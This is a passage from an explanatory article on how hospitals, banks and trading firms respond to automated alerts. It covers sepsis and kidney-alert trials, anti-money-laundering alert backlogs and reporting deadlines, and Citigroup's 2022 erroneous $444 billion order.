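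SCREEN, the Saudi trial, provides stronger evidence because groups of wards received the alerts in random order. Every ward began with the alerts hidden, and one group after another switched to visible alerts until all the wards had them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reported the 15% lower adjusted risk of death in hospital. If that estimate is right, the alerts prevented about one death for every 206 patients admitted, according to Critical Care Reviews.

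The two groups are hard to compare because the wards had hidden alerts mostly before the worst of the pandemic and visible alerts mostly during it. In the group with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 when they were admitted, compared with 5.2% in the other group, and more had weakened immune systems. If patients in the visible-alert group were sicker at the start but died at the same rate, that would suggest the alerts helped. But the estimated size of the benefit would then depend entirely on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

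*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's essay in Sensible Medicine, argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. The physician had predicted that screening would be less specific than a well-trained doctor and would lead to overtreatment, and sees the higher rates of resuscitation calls, dialysis and gut infection as confirmation. The essay also calculates from the crude death rates that screening prevented one death per 1,000 patients. This is a mistake, because the crude rate was slightly higher with visible alerts.

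The essay is right that a small unadjusted difference calls for caution, but the same caution applies to the harms. COVID-19 can damage the kidneys, so the pandemic could also explain some of the extra dialysis. Anyone who distrusts the adjusted figure for deaths has little reason to trust those for dialysis and infections. The alerts probably led to more treatment and may have saved some lives. Patients who triggered a visible alert were about twice as likely to receive intravenous fluids within twelve hours (14.4% against 6.8%), a larger change than the trial found in blood tests.

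Alerts may also speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The alert mainly brought forward treatment that most patients would have received within a few hours. Only three of the eleven studies in the review measured effects on care or patients. The other eight tested only how well the software predicted sepsis.

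An alert can't speed up a response if the doctor already suspects sepsis when it arrives. This was a weakness of the first sepsis model from Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The model had learned partly from doctors' suspicions. Epic has since released a second version, which it says performs better, and these figures don't measure that version's performance.

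None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to respond sooner or later. A hospital that wants a time limit for sepsis alerts therefore has to base it on how fast the illness can progress and what its staff can manage. The Chinese emergency department's fifteen-minute limit for its core team is defensible, but no trial has shown that it is better than thirty minutes.

### An alert without a treatment

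Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, are a useful test of whether simply telling doctors about a problem helps. The condition often causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it, so an alert can give them information they would otherwise miss.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the record. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up disappeared for 48 hours, but only for that person. The typical patient had seven such clinicians.

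The alerts did not improve patient outcomes overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without. With alerts, clinicians did record the diagnosis more often (70% against 63%) and order slightly more urine tests and intravenous fluids.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, though this could easily have been chance.

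If the alerts caused this difference, they led to one extra death for every fourteen patients at the non-teaching hospitals. That would be a very large effect for a pop-up that offered only low-risk tests, and the extra tests and fluids did not appear to explain it. Before any alerts started at the two hospitals with more deaths, Wilson and colleagues had already planned to compare the six hospitals, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the two non-teaching hospitals had just 765 patients. Some or all of the apparent harm may therefore be due to chance.

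Even so, the result should worry hospitals that regard alerts as harmless. The ethics boards had allowed the researchers to enrol patients without their consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare. Safety monitors reviewed the data four times during the trial, but they did not analyse each hospital separately, so they could easily have missed a danger confined to two small hospitals.

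Earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, which are weaker evidence, gave much more favourable results than the three randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten of these earlier studies, seven of which reported better results for patients. Two of the randomised trials found signs of harm in some groups. Training that hospitals introduced along with the alerts may explain some of the difference.

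*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts, but patients were more likely to receive dialysis. More dialysis could mean that doctors recognised serious cases in time or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

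The lack of benefit probably arose because a doctor could read the alert at once, agree with it and still have no clear next step. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, and the training before the trial by Wilson and colleagues did not suggest what clinicians should do. The alert would therefore fail the process industries' rule that every alarm needs a defined response.

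*EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes a later trial in which Wilson and other researchers tested more specific alerts, for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Among more than 5,000 patients, the alerts led doctors to stop significantly more of these drugs. One subgroup also had better outcomes, though subgroup results are less reliable than overall ones. The trial suggests that doctors act more readily on alerts about a particular decision.

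### The sepsis alert and the dialysis patient

A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in his hospital's emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

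Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

The account comes mainly from Hart, and the hospital would not comment. Nobody can know what effect the fluids would have had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, gives no exact date and describes the treatment only as potentially inappropriate.

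The sepsis alert may well have been correct, and the woman's blood pressure certainly needed urgent attention. Hart objected to giving this patient the standard treatment, so even a perfectly accurate alert would not have settled what to do. The calculation that compares true alerts with false ones assumes that acting on a true alert helps, but giving fluid might not help a patient whose kidneys can't remove it.

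This is the main reason a duty to respond to a clinical alert cannot be a duty to comply with it. Hart had to go to the patient quickly, examine her and take the warning seriously, and he did. If he had dismissed the alert from across the room, his refusal would have been much harder to defend, even if he had been right about the fluids. He also told the charge nurse why he objected, so someone else could check his reasoning and find another treatment.

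Unlike pilots with an RA, clinicians often have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, cites how patients answer questions and how they walk as examples. But this argument can be taken too far, since doctors usually overrode the kidney-dose alerts for poor reasons.

Clinicians can also judge an alert better if they know what triggered it. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins argues that AI tools should show the signals behind a recommendation, not just a score. If a sepsis alert listed low blood pressure as its main trigger, a nurse could ask whether dialysis, bleeding or a new drug explained the reading. She would still need to act on the blood pressure, whatever its cause.

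The hospital in Nevada described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. By Hart's account, the protocol had the opposite effect that day because the charge nurse treated an overridable alert as binding. Hart's patient got a different treatment because a physician happened to be close enough to hear the argument. A better protocol would have required an immediate bedside assessment, listed kidney failure among the reasons to call a doctor before giving fluids, and named the doctor to call.

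## How long may a bank take over a money-laundering alert?

An American bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The count starts when the bank detects facts that may call for a report, which can be long after the alert. The bank has no fixed deadline for starting to review an alert.

A delay of a few days usually does less harm at a bank than on a hospital ward. The payment has normally gone through by the time an analyst reads the alert, and any report the bank files mainly gives investigators a lead. But if an alert waits six months, a launderer may be able to keep using the account all that time.

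### From payment to report

Monitoring software checks transactions against fixed rules, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week, or uses a statistical model to score how unusual a payment is for the customer. An analyst reviews each alert and closes it if there is an ordinary explanation. Otherwise the analyst opens a case. An investigator then studies the customer's history and the other parties to the payments, and a senior employee or a committee decides whether to file a SAR.

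Reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns Bank of America, restates the legal test. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more in total if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise that it does.
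- The customer has arranged the transactions to avoid reporting or record-keeping rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

An alert by itself rarely meets this test. For example, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up deposits to avoid that report is a crime. Yet FinCEN (2025) and four other federal agencies confirmed in an FAQ that deposits close to $10,000 do not in themselves require a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer was trying to avoid the report.

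The investigator may ask the customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. American regulators confirmed this in a joint statement in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The bank must not reveal that a SAR exists.

Some institutions put another automated step between the alert and the first analyst. At Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, software called Event Processor grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. Staff investigated only groups that scored 20 or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

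Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). In a 2018 study, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many alerts end in a report, because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs begin with a tip from a branch employee. The data are also nine years old, and banks have changed their software since.

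### When does the bank "detect" something?

Under FinCEN's long-standing guidance, repeated in the federal bank examiners' manual, the 30 days begin when the bank, through its review or other information, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity meets the test for a report. Software highlighting a transaction for review does not count as "initial detection". The guidance recommends a prompt review but gives no number of days. If a crime is under way and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

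This is a sensible reading of the rule, since an unusual payment may turn out to be an inheritance or the proceeds of a house sale. If the 30 days ran from every alert, banks would file reports on customers they had not properly investigated. But under this reading, a bank's deadlines also appear to fall later if it looks at its alerts less.

Suppose a restaurant owner makes four cash deposits of $9,000 in one week, and the bank's software raises an alert on 2 March 2026. A bank investigator later learns that the restaurant closed in January, which leaves no obvious source for the cash. The dates below are for a bank that reviews the alert promptly and for one with a backlog.

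| | Prompt review | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alert | 2 March | 2 March |
| Analyst opens it | 9 March | 1 September |
| Investigator learns that the restaurant has closed | 16 March | 8 September |
| SAR due 30 days after that discovery | 15 April | 8 October |
| Time from alert to deadline | 44 days | 220 days |

The second bank might argue that its report of 8 October was on time. That argument is weak if the bank's own files showed in March that the restaurant had closed. The legal test includes "reason to suspect", so a regulator could argue that the bank had reason to suspect the owner as soon as it held both facts, even though no employee had connected them. The bank's argument is stronger if the only evidence of the closure was outside the bank.

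A regulator can also penalise the second bank without settling the date of detection. American banks must have a working anti-money-laundering programme, including controls to find and report suspicious transactions. A bank that leaves an alert unopened for six months will struggle to show that its controls work, whatever the deadline for that report.

The extra 30 days apply only when the bank has no suspect. The restaurant owner is a known customer, so neither bank could use them. A bank might need them if somebody had opened the account with a stolen identity. In that case, a bank that detected the activity on 16 March would have until 15 May.

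If the owner continues to make suspicious deposits, the first bank may follow FinCEN's schedule for continuing activity. After filing on 15 April, it would file a second SAR by 13 August, covering the 90 days to 14 July. FinCEN and the other agencies said in October 2025 that a bank has no duty to review every customer again after a SAR, as long as its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch further suspicious activity. Many banks had come to treat the schedule as imposing that duty.

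### How a backlog grows

A backlog can build up without anyone deciding to ignore an alert. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts each working day and can review 900. After a year of 250 working days, 25,000 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait about 28 working days for review. If business growth then doubles the number of daily alerts and the team stays the same size, the backlog will pass 100,000 in about fourteen weeks.

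New York's Department of Financial Services found that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, during a period of rapid growth, had accumulated more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. Coinbase had filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity. Those reports were late even under the reading of "detection" that favors banks. In a January 2023 settlement, Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

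The same regulator fined Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, $40 million in April 2025. Block's backlog had grown from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. If each alert took twenty minutes, clearing that backlog would have taken 28 people a full year, not counting new alerts.

The number of unread alerts is a poor measure of recovery from a backlog, because a hurried reviewer who wrongly closes an alert reduces that number just as much as one who investigates it properly. A bank would do better to set its own time limit for opening an alert, track the age of the oldest ones and have a second person re-check a sample of closed alerts.

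Understaffing can also delay work after the first review. The brokerage UBS Financial Services had too few staff to keep up with its cases, according to a 2018 FinCEN order summarised in Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. FinCEN's second order, in August 2026, found that the firm had failed to properly monitor about 61,500 wire transfers, worth $10.5 billion, over four years. The penalty rose from $14.5 million to $125 million, largely because the firm had not made the changes it promised in 2018.

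### Alerts that reach nobody

A bank can keep its backlog short by sending fewer alerts to investigators, which is legitimate if the excluded alerts are worthless. Merrill's own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups of alerts scoring below its threshold of 20 would have led to suspicious activity reports. Merrill and Bank of America did not lower the threshold until December 2023.

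The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokerages, found that Merrill had failed to file hundreds of suspicious activity reports (SARs), covering hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. Some involved accounts that had already been through SAR reviews. In June 2026, Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. After lowering the threshold, Merrill reviewed the old groups and filed many reports.

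Nobody at Merrill had opened those groups, so under a narrow reading of "detection", the 30 days had never begun. The SEC's action shows that relying on that reading is risky. Merrill may not have known which groups were suspicious, but it knew that its threshold was leaving suspicious ones unopened.

A threshold that missed nothing would create a great deal of work, though. Suppose 100,000 groups fall below the threshold and one in 200 would have led to a SAR. Reviewing each for twenty minutes would take about 33,000 hours and produce 500 SARs, or one for every 67 hours of work. A bank might reasonably decide to spend those hours on riskier customers instead. That decision is much easier to defend if the bank made it openly, tested it and revised it when the results were bad.

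Bank of America's wider programme had the same weakness. In a December 2024 order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that the bank's monitoring system lacked appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into case investigations. The bank had also put too few resources into the investigations. More than a year later, it was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC found that the bank had known about the problem for years.

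In October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, which included credit for the OCC's $750 million fine. *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026) reports that the bank failed to report more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions on time. The bank must also pay for a third party to help it search past transactions for any it missed. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) reports that the OCC also fined American Express's bank $350 million that month, partly for late suspicious activity reports.

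Bank of America admitted that it had broken the law "willfully". To show wilfulness in civil cases of this kind, FinCEN has to prove only reckless disregard or wilful blindness, not that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. A bank whose managers receive reports of a growing backlog and do nothing is therefore in serious danger of committing a wilful violation, even if every analyst is working as hard as possible.

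Software can also close alerts before anyone reads them. In May 2026, the OCC ordered Community Federal Savings Bank in New York to improve its controls (Willkie, *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls*, 2026). The bank's automated triage system had closed "a very high percentage" of alerts, some of which should have gone to a person for further review.

If only 4% of alerts lead to a SAR, even a perfect triage system would close almost all of them, so the high percentage is not in itself evidence of a problem. The bank needs to know how many of the closed alerts were suspicious, which it can estimate by having investigators re-check a random sample. If they find five suspicious alerts in a sample of 1,000, and the system closes 200,000 alerts a year, it is probably missing about 1,000 suspicious alerts a year.

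TD Bank's failure was larger and came before the alert stage. According to the US Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its US transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Most of these transactions generated no alert, so a count of overdue alerts would have greatly understated the failure. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and paid about $3 billion in total, including a $1.3 billion FinCEN penalty.

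Coinbase's European business had a similar gap by accident. The Central Bank of Ireland found that faults in its monitoring system had left more than 30 million transactions, worth about €176 billion, without proper monitoring over twelve months in 2021 and 2022. The company took almost three years to finish checking them and then filed 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about one for every 11,000 transactions. Some of the reports concerned suspected child sexual exploitation, drug trafficking and fraud. The Central Bank fined the company €21.5 million in November 2025.

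These cases suggest that a deadline that runs from detection works only if someone also measures what happens before detection. A bank could file every SAR within 30 days of an investigator discovering suspicious activity and still miss most of the laundering in its accounts.

### Deadlines in Britain and the European Union

British law requires people who work in banks and other regulated businesses to disclose suspected money laundering "as soon as practicable", but does not set a number of days. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the duty applies when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money, based on information they received through their work. Failing to disclose it in time is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. An employee normally meets the duty by telling the bank's nominated officer,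 who decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency.

"Reasonable grounds" makes this an objective test. An analyst who had read about the closed restaurant and the four deposits could not avoid liability simply by saying they had suspected nothing. An analyst who had not yet opened the alert would have a better defence, because the information might not have reached them. The bank would still have to explain to its regulator why the alert was unread.

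EU Regulation 2024/1624 will apply to banks across the Union from 10 July 2027. Banks must report suspicions promptly, whatever the amount, and answer questions from the national financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, within five working days.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 30 days from detection, or 60 with no suspect | As soon as practicable | Promptly |
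| Smallest amount for a bank | $5,000 | None | None |
| A payment that has not yet gone through | The reporting rule does not require the bank to stop it | The bank may need consent to proceed, and can treat seven working days without a refusal as consent | The bank must hold it and report, but may proceed after three working days without contrary instructions |

The British and European rules are stricter for a simple case. An investigator in London who understood the restaurant owner's deposits on 16 March would have trouble justifying a delay until 15 April to report them, although an American bank could file that day and still meet its deadline. The British and European rules are also harder to plan around, since a bank cannot know in advance how long a regulator will allow for a complicated investigation.

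What happens to pending payments probably matters more to the customer than the difference in deadlines. In Britain and the EU, a bank's suspicion can delay someone's rent or wages for days, and the bank may be unable to explain why. When the alert is false, the bank's own figures may not show this harm.

### Do penalties produce useless reports?

Critics argue that the fear of penalties makes banks report too much. Filing an unnecessary SAR takes a little of an analyst's time, but failing to file a necessary one may contribute to an enormous fine. The calculation from the sepsis example applies here. If a needless report costs the bank $200 and a missed one adds $20,000 to its expected penalties, the bank saves money by filing whenever the chance that a report is necessary exceeds about 1%. About 99 of every 100 reports filed at that threshold would be unnecessary, but the bank doesn't bear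 the burden on the investigators who read them or the harm to customers whose details go into a government database.

The economist Előd Takáts formalized this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, banks that face excessive fines file more reports, on transactions that are less and less suspicious, until investigators can no longer pick out the important ones. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of filing.

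The Bank Policy Institute's survey gives the critics some support. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. But the institute's members would benefit from lighter rules, and the figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

Some reports are also useful only when combined with others. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports from banks and other businesses on cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas. The reports described about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity, as Morrison Foerster notes. Hundreds of victims' transfers could lead investigators to the same accounts, even though a single transfer might give them nothing to pursue. That is a good reason to keep some reports that look useless individually, but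 it doesn't justify a report on every customer who deposits $9,000.

The US Treasury now largely agrees with the critics about low-value reports. When the agencies issued their answers in October 2025, Under Secretary John Hurley said in a statement published by FinCEN (2025) that SARs should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". The answers remove some reasons for defensive work by dropping the supposed duty to review customers again and confirming that banks do not have to document a decision not to file.

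Even so, fear of penalties cannot explain everything that went wrong at the banks above. Regulators punished them mainly for alerts that nobody read, thresholds that managers knew were faulty and transactions that the software never checked. Filing more SARs on the alerts analysts did read would not have solved any of those problems. A bank that responds to these penalties by filing defensive reports may even make its backlog worse, because the investigators who write them have less time for unread alerts.

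### What would American reform change?

FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes on 7 April 2026. The rules would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to higher-risk ones, according to its fact sheet (2026). In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and that a programme can be effective even if it misses minor ones, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Federal bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking significant enforcement action.

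Three other regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the proposals, regulators would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and leave aside "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. None of the proposals was final in late October 2026. FinCEN has suggested that its rule take effect twelve months after it becomes final, so banks are unlikely to be working under it before late 2027.

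The proposal also encourages banks to use new technology. Regulators would give weight to innovative monitoring, including monitoring that uses artificial intelligence, if it produces demonstrable results, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The requirement for results is important because Community Federal's triage system, which was also a way to save investigators' time, got the bank into trouble by closing alerts that deserved attention.

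The 30-day deadline comes from a separate regulation on SARs, so a programme rule alone would not give banks more time. It would mainly change how regulators treat mistakes. A bank that filed one report on the thirty-fourth day would have less to fear, but a backlog of 100,000 alerts would still be a systemic failure. Merrill's threshold is a harder case, because the proposal allows for banks missing some suspicious transactions. But for more than three years before it acted, Merrill had its own analyses showing what it was missing. A rule that rewards banks for concentrating on the greatest risks should not protect a bank that ignores its own test results.

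## What must a trading firm do when its own systems warn of a bad order?

A trading firm must block orders that are far too large or badly priced, watch its trading as it happens and act on alerts as soon as possible. Citigroup's London brokerage failed to do this on 2 May 2022. One of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's systems produced more than a thousand warnings, but no one acted on them in time. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

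### What the rules require

Order systems use hard and soft blocks, as prescribing software does. Hard blocks are easier to justify in trading than in prescribing, because a delayed trade rarely injures anyone.

The European Union's detailed rules are in a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the Union. The current British text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. A soft block that a trader can dismiss alone involves none of these steps, so it makes sense only as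 an extra precaution.

Once trading starts, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor it. Under Article 16, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a process for acting "as soon as possible after an alert has been generated", which may mean withdrawing from the market. The FCA explains in a companion rule for exchanges that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

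The five-second limit applies to the computer. The rule sets no specific deadline for the human response, but its wording counts the response time from the alert. A trading firm therefore can't argue, as an American bank with a backlog can about its 30-day deadline, that the time begins only once an investigator understands the evidence. RTS 6 allows more time for alerts about possible market manipulation, which may appear at the start of the next trading day. Those alerts are for investigation, and a few hours' delay does not let a runaway algorithm keep selling. Britain revised the chapter in October 2025, but it changed only the rules on firms' annual self-assessments, not those on alerts.

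The American equivalent is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that exceed set credit limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule has no five-second standard for alerts, so an American case depends more on whether the firm's controls were reasonable as a whole.

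### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader was hedging a client's trade on a British bank holiday. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million in the box for units, each of which was worth more than $7,600.

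The trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed had failed, and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks. Only 18 lines were visible at once, so the whole list filled 40 screens. The order triggered a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, gave no total. It read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the value of the whole basket.) The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down.

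The hard blocks removed orders worth $248 billion, 58 of the 349 in the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window that asked for final confirmation and showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and began to sell the rest in small pieces scheduled across the whole day. Its own controls suspended 242 orders. The gradual schedule probably did more than any person to limit the damage. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

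### The alerts that nobody acted on

At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, the desk that monitored these orders had handed its work to another team because its staff were on leave. The desk was already understaffed, and one job had been vacant for a year. The covering team normally monitored orders from outside clients.

Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, the team's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. In a chemical plant, more than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. But the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large British firms, found that the screen visibly linked all 284 alerts to one desk and one trader. One phone call might have been enough, but the team was answering clients' questions about the falling market, ringing other trading desks and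 searching the news for an explanation. It did not learn that Citigroup had placed the orders until a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled them.

A separate risk team watched for disorderly trading across the firm, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that the algorithm had suspended for sending too many messages. The team emailed the covering team at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. The filter only partly explains this delay, because eight alerts got through. Email was also a poor choice for an emergency in which the firm was selling an average of about $100 million of shares a minute.

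The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall exposure. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, which was growing fast. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30. If the selling was steady, the firm sold about $350 million more in those three and a half minutes. A firm that relies on cancellation as its last safeguard should make sure its traders can cancel an order at the first attempt.

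### Who or what failed?

The regulators' findings support the following division, though some of the failures have more than one cause.

| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The trader typed the value in the wrong box and checked only one field | Individual |
| The field showed a believable figure when the price feed failed | Design |
| One click dismissed hundreds of unread warnings | Design |
| No hard block limited the value of the whole basket | Design |
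| The trader approved a second window that showed $196 billion | Individual |
| Nobody had reviewed a price control since loosening it in March 2020 | Monitoring |
| The monitoring desk had a vacancy and no one at work that morning | Staffing |
| The covering team did not pass on 284 alerts | Monitoring and staffing |
| Software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts from the risk team | Design |
| The risk team sent an email after 35 minutes and waited four hours to follow it up | Monitoring |

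The second window is the best evidence against the trader. It showed one clear figure, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, with no list to scroll through, and a careful trader should have stopped on seeing it.

In November 2020, another trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up similar to the first window and confirmed an order that went wrong. That trader said the warning appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the system may have trained traders to click through its warnings. This is plausible and would be similar to the alert fatigue found on hospital wards, but neither regulator measured how often traders saw the pop-up or how long they spent reading it.

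The missing hard block mattered more than either window. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 the block cancelled any basket worth more than $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order. It would hardly ever have obstructed legitimate business, because it allowed baskets almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended.

London had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each share in a basket. But the average order in this basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. After the error, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million. In theory, 349 orders just below that limit could still add up to $87 billion, so the whole basket needs a limit too. Citigroup added one in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error and nine years after it had done so in New York.

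### What the firm already knew

Citigroup had plenty of notice that its staff were not using alerts well. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a large purchase and a large sale that were meant to offset each other. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until it was too late, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts one after another. The firm's own review concluded that it needed to rank alerts.

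In August 2020, internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. They warned that mistaken orders could reach the market and disrupt it. Two months later, a compliance review made a similar criticism of the business that traded individual shares. Both reports described the weakness behind the 2022 error, though neither predicted the exact error.

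Citigroup had also missed bad orders because its systems gave no warning. In May 2021, an exchange noticed that the firm was sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. By the time staff stopped the system, it had generated more than a million orders. Four months earlier, a software bug had switched off the control that should have caught the duplicates, so it raised no alert. Staff who assume that no alert means no problem make the same error of omission as the nurse with the silent sepsis monitor.

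The PRA credits Citigroup with fixing most of the problems its auditors had identified and keeping the regulator informed. In the November 2020 audit of electronic trading, the auditors judged the firm's main automated checks effective. But the firm was slow to deal with the remaining weaknesses, and the regulator had warned it about its controls several years in a row.

### Why the firm paid £61.6 million

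Both regulators fined the firm in May 2024. To calculate the fines, they started with a percentage of the revenue of the business concerned, based on how serious the breaches were.

| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue used | £480.8 million | £242 million |
| Percentage for seriousness | 15% | 25% |
| Starting figure | £72.1 million | £60.5 million |
| Reduction after other factors | 45% | 20% |
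| Discount for settling early | 30% | 30% |
| Penalty | £27.8 million | £33.9 million |

The FCA based its penalty on revenue from May 2013 onwards, when New York gained its basket limit and London did not, so the penalty reflects nine years without that control more than a quarter of an hour of selling. The PRA used revenue from 2021 alone but criticised a wider range of failures over four years. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading.

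The regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total, and neither notice penalised the trader or the monitoring staff. The FCA treated the firm's breaches as negligent or inadvertent. British regulators can also hold senior managers personally responsible for failures in their area, but they did not impose these penalties under that regime. Punishing the firm makes sense here, since the trader could not have installed a basket limit or filled the vacancy on the monitoring desk.

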